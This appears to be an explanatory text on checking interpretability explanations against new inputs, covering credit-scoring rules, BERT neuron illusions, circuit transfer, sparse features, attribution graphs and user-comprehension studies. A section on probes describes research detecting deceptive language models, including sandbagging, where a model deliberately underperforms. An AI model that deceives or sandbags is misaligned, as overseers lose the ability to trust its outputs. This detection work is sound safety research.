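An auditor who cannot prove anything about the model's form can still test an explanation by using it to predict the model's outputs on new inputs and checking those predictions. This can reveal that an explanation fits only the examples it came from, provided the new inputs differ from those examples in a way that affects the model's output.

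### How to run the test

The test has four steps:

- Make the explanation from one set of inputs.
- Choose a second set that differs from the first in a known way.
- Write down what the explanation predicts for the second set, and how large an error would count as a failure.
- Run the model on the second set and compare its outputs with the predictions.

An auditor has to use the explanation to predict the model's outputs before seeing them. Otherwise, the auditor can adjust the explanation to fit the outputs, or leave out inputs for which the explanation predicts the wrong output.

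Suppose the lender's score is really 0.2 + 0.5 × savings − 0.3 × debt. Everyone in the auditor's sample has equal savings and income, so the rule 0.2 + 0.5 × income − 0.3 × debt fits the sample perfectly. For a new applicant with an income of 0.8, savings of 0.2 and a debt of 0.5, the rule predicts a score of 0.45, but the model gives 0.15. A second sample from another city would not reveal the error if savings and income were equal there too, even if the applicants differed widely in age or occupation.

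*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proves a theorem that explains why. Suppose a learned function and the function it imitates each depend on only a few features. If the learned function fits enough training examples, then with high probability it is also accurate on any new data where those few features have the same distribution, even if all the other features change. The same reasoning applies to an explanation that imitates a model. New applicants therefore test the rule only if the features that the rule or the model uses are distributed differently among them.

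The auditor knows which features the rule uses, but not which ones the model uses. One sensible test is to find applicants who don't fit a correlation in the original data, such as people with high incomes and low savings. Another is to set a feature in the rule to a value outside its original range. In both cases, the auditor should leave out combinations of values that no applicant could have.

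The right comparison is with the model's outputs, not with whether the applicants repaid their loans, because a rule can be right about borrowers and wrong about the model. Two benchmarks help to interpret the error. Suppose the rule is off by 0.08 on average for the new applicants:

- If always guessing the average score is off by 0.09, the rule has almost no predictive value for these applicants.
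- If a rule of the same kind fitted to the new applicants is off by 0.07, the old rule has transferred well, and most of the error comes from using such a simple rule.
- If the newly fitted rule is off by only 0.01, the model follows a simple rule for the new applicants too, but a different one.

A pass is evidence only about the group the auditor tested, not about a third group that differs in some other way.

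### One neuron with several meanings

Researchers often interpret a neuron in a language model by looking for what the sentences that activate it most have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the answer can depend on where the sentences come from. One example is neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the ones that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described a character taking an object out of a bag or a pocket.

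The study used about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. For each of 25 randomly chosen neurons, two annotators looked at the ten sentences that activated it most strongly and at a random selection, without knowing which was which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of cases for the top sentences, compared with 14 per cent for the random selections. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

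The researchers also replaced the neurons with random directions in the network's internal space, and both annotators found patterns 82 per cent of the time. A clear pattern in one dataset is therefore poor evidence that a neuron has a special role.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own part of BERT's internal space, and sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to come from one cluster and share a topic, but which cluster that is depends on the dataset. The annotators were also inclined to see patterns, which contributed to the illusion.

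Some directions kept their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted how often common words appeared as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, the frequency rose or fell steadily for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. It did so in all four datasets for only 1.9 per cent of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce across all four. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

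### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

A neuron's label is a loose description, so it can be hard to decide whether a new sentence contradicts it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) ran a more exact test in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They simplified part of a network, as researchers often do to make it easier to interpret, and then ran the simplified version as a model so that they could compare its prediction for every input with the original's.

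The original networks were small transformers that read sequences of brackets, such as ([])[], and predicted which type of bracket would close next. There were 20 types. The 200,000 training sequences had brackets nested up to ten deep. The test sequences had either familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets, new arrangements, or deeper nesting.

The network decides which earlier bracket to match by comparing lists of numbers that represent the brackets. Friedman and colleagues compressed these lists, using 1,000 training sequences to choose which dimensions to keep. With only four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. The compressed lists seemed to record whether a bracket's depth was odd or even,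 which was usually enough for familiar arrangements. They lost finer differences that the original needed for new ones.

Another simplification made the network attend only to the bracket with the highest score, instead of spreading its attention over several. The simplified network matched the original well on new arrangements but not on deeper nesting, where the original was about 75 per cent accurate and the simplified network was slightly more accurate. A researcher who used the simplified network to explain the original would have underestimated how often the original made mistakes on deeper nesting.

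The researchers found a similar gap in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions of the networks agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest when the next character belonged to a word that had already appeared. Simplifying one component reduced agreement on these words to 75 per cent for Java and as little as 61 per cent for an unfamiliar language. But the researchers found no clear gap on another kind of unfamiliar input, Java code with deeper nesting.

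Friedman and colleagues suggest that using unfamiliar examples to choose the simplification might reduce these gaps. The test would then need a third set of inputs, since the second set would be part of the data behind the explanation. The experiments covered only small networks and simplified one component at a time.

### Circuits on new versions of a task

More recent studies have run the same kind of test on circuits in larger language models. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, created 32 versions of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. In one task, the model is given a description of which object is in which box and has to output what a particular box contains. They found a circuit for each version using 600 prompts, then tested it on 200 new prompts from the same version and 200 from another.

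They measured faithfulness, which compares how strongly the circuit and the full model favor the right answer. It is 1 if the circuit favors the right answer as strongly as the full model does, and 0 if the circuit does no better than a model with every component disabled. They tested each circuit on the other version and compared its faithfulness with that of the circuit found for that version. They counted a failure only if the tested circuit fell short by more than random variation between prompts could explain.

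Across three models, they tested 136 pairs of versions:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both circuits worked on the other version | 43 |
| Only one did | 86 |
| Neither did | 7 |

Of the 272 transfers, counting each direction separately, 172 (63 per cent) succeeded. Some of the failures were large. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. But for the task of continuing a repeated sequence, all nine pairs transferred in both directions.

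Finding a circuit on a broader set of prompts can still fail, because the result may combine separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues show this by mixing addition problems with the box task. The circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit for the box task had 0.12 on addition. The circuit found on an equal mixture passed on both, scoring 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. But it looks more like two mechanisms than one the tasks share, since 15 per cent of its connections came only from the addition circuit and 55 per cent only from the box circuit, while 28 per cent belonged to both.

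Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts by which connections matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses. In the terms used for the credit model, their method tries to find suitable regions from the model's behaviour instead of assuming that a task is a single region.

Some circuits do hold up well. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) examines how a model makes a verb agree with its subject when another noun comes between them. On a measure of how well the circuit controls agreement by itself, it scored 83 per cent on the original type of sentence and 81 to 88 per cent on most altered versions. The exception was adding an adverb after the second noun, which suggests that part of the circuit works only when the verb comes directly after a noun phrase.

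When a circuit fails on new prompts, the model may be using a different mechanism, or it may have stopped doing the task properly. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) found the second on arithmetic problems written in words. If the circuit for the usual format did not carry over, the ability did not either, but a circuit that did carry over was a less reliable sign that the ability would too. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) also links how well a model generalises to whether it uses a stable circuit across inputs. An auditor should therefore record the model's accuracy on the new prompts as well as the circuit's faithfulness.

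### Probes and sparse features

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal values to detect something, such as whether the model is being deceptive. Researchers usually measure its success by the AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen deceptive answer a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

*Rift* (2026) reports an AUC of 1 for probes of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that were trained on lies about one subject and tested on another, for every pairing of geography, science and history. This is weaker evidence of a general deception signal than it appears, because the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned to recognise it. A stricter test would change the form of deception as well as the topic.

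Probes often perform worse when the form does change. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested probes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three new deception datasets. The directions that an ordinary probe relied on most seemed to encode surface features of its training data. Yoo and Skapars had a language model compare the examples at the two ends of each direction and judge whether the difference would apply to other kinds of deception. They then trained probes on only the best-rated directions, which closed 78 per cent of the gap to an ideal benchmark on reports about insider trading, but only 25 per cent on sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly.

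Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that there may be no single signal of deception. The best universal probe improved the AUC by only 0.032, while choosing a probe to match each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They calculated the larger figure by choosing the best probes after seeing the results, so it is an upper limit on what an auditor could expect. Their tests on artificial data suggest that an auditor who knows the type of deception in advance can reach this limit. The choice of training prompt explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in probe performance.

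Sparse autoencoders break a network's internal values into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that show whether a model can answer a question from the text provided. On the type of question used to select them, the best features were about 80 per cent accurate and ordinary probes about 90 per cent. Results on other datasets varied widely. Several features worked well on questions about equations, but only a few did on some of the other datasets. Features that ranked near the top on the original type of question did not reliably transfer better than those ranked lower.

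### An exact match on one prompt

An explanation can match a model exactly on one input and still provide little evidence about others. Attribution graphs, a method from the AI company Anthropic, are a good example because their creators explain precisely how the match arises. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses these graphs to describe the steps a language model takes to produce its next word.

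A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process the information at each word. The researchers trained a replacement for the MLPs, made of features that are easier to interpret than neurons, and the resulting model can run on any prompt. For an 18-layer model, the largest replacement version chose the same next word as the original on 50 per cent of a varied set of prompts. The set excluded the easiest cases, since it included only prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence.

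To explain a particular prompt, they then build a local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns and some scaling factors at the values they have in the original model on that prompt, and add an error term wherever the replacement features do not reproduce an MLP's output. All the internal values and outputs then match the original model's exactly.

In a simplified case, an MLP outputs 7 on the prompt and the replacement outputs 5, so an error term of 2 corrects the output to 7. If the MLP outputs 3 on another prompt and the replacement outputs 6, the old correction gives 8 instead of 3. A replacement that always output 0 would also match exactly on the first prompt, with an error term of 7. Because the match is guaranteed whether the replacement is good or bad, the size of the error terms is more informative. The average error before correction was about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer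 model and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model.

The researchers compare the method to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point and gets worse further away. They add that even a replacement with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the model's and fail on unfamiliar inputs. In one example, someone disguised a request for malicious software by scrambling its spelling and capital letters. The graph showed almost nothing but error terms for the scrambled words, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

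Fixing the attention patterns also limits what a graph can predict. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier mention, but not why the model attended to that mention. If the text also mentioned an Uncle Bob, this graph would not show which name the model would output after "Uncle".

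### Testing the graph by changing the model

Ameisen and colleagues changed features inside the original model and checked whether the effects agreed with the graph, rather than relying on the exact match. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph shows one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the answer. When they reversed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit changed to 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. By the same logic, reversing the features for a second number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the first result.

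They also compared one feature's influence on another in the graphs with the effect on the second feature of removing the first, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. In a broader test, they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so they pointed in broadly the same direction, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

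These results are reasonable evidence that the graphs identify real influences over short distances. They are weaker as tests of predictions fixed in advance, because the researchers usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. The interventions also kept the original prompt and its attention patterns, so they did not test whether the explanation would hold for other prompts.

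### From one prompt to many

The replacement model also has connections between features that are the same for every prompt, and these connections might describe the model more generally. But millions of features share the same internal space, so two features can have a strong connection even if they are never active together, in which case the connection has no effect on the model's normal behaviour. The researchers can filter out these connections by giving more weight to features that are often active together, but the result then depends on the prompts used to measure how often that happens.

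The researchers had more success with addition, because they could test every case. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. Most of the connections between these features made sense, and they formed a more general version of the circuit for 36 + 59. Testing every sum also exposed mistakes in labels the researchers had based on examples. For instance, they had labeled one feature as representing any sum that ends in 5, when it was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The general connections still left out the effects of attention.

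Outside such a small domain, features may be too specific to support a general explanation. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. They usually handle this by grouping related features by hand, but different members of a group may be active on different prompts, which makes it hard to check whether a mechanism found on one prompt also operates on others.

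Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe a joint project in which researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations replicated and extended the method. The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* examines how stable the features in attribution graphs are across related prompts. Its evidence comes from short factual prompts given to a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, and its author does not claim that the results extend to long chains of reasoning, adversarial prompts or larger models.

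### What readers take from local explanations

Even if every explanation is accurate, a reader may draw the wrong conclusions about the whole model. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues tested this in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), using a model that predicted whether borrowers would miss a loan payment. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time, with colours showing SHAP's estimates of how much each feature raised or lowered the predicted risk. They could also load more requests, or enter an imaginary one and see the prediction. Forty people took part under supervision and 107 online.

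Participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several stages:

| Stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many predictions were right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

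The supervised participants got 2.85 of the eight questions right on average and the online participants 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. They had learned something, but much less than the online group in particular had believed. Most credit models would be far harder to understand than this one, which used only seven features with 384 possible combinations.

Six participants described their reasoning aloud. Some assumed that a feature's effect always ran in the same direction, and called the model illogical when they found an exception. An auditor makes the same assumption if they see only positive weights for income and conclude that a higher income never lowers the score.

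No group took the test without explanations, so the study does not show that the explanations made people's predictions worse. The online participants also rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanations, which means that much of their overconfidence did not come from the explanations.

In *Incremental XAI* (2024), local explanations helped people understand the cases they came with, but the benefit did not last when people had to predict new cases without an explanation. On unusual cases, error was 17.7 per cent lower among people trained with broader explanations than among those trained with local ones.

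In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues asked 200 people about four types of explanation, including local and global ones. Some questions were about information that the explanation did not contain. For example, one local explanation showed how a prediction would change with the values of two features, and people were asked how important those features were, which could not be determined from the explanation. Participants did best on such questions with counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would alter the decision, but even then only 39 per cent answered correctly. People who read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits. The explanations people understood most easily were also the ones they were most likely to overinterpret.

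How well people feel they understand a model may not reflect how much of the model an explanation covers. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added explanations written by a language model to charts about a model's behaviour. This raised people's ratings of their understanding by 0.36 on the study's scale for local explanations and 0.32 for global ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trust rose by almost the same amount for both. The study measured how well people felt they understood, so it does not show whether they could predict the model's behaviour any better.

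In Chromik and colleagues' study, 85 per cent of the supervised participants and 69 per cent of those online agreed that the procedure helped them judge their own understanding. An auditor could use it as a check before answering the regulator, by writing down the scores they expect for a few unfamiliar applicants and then asking the lender to run the model.
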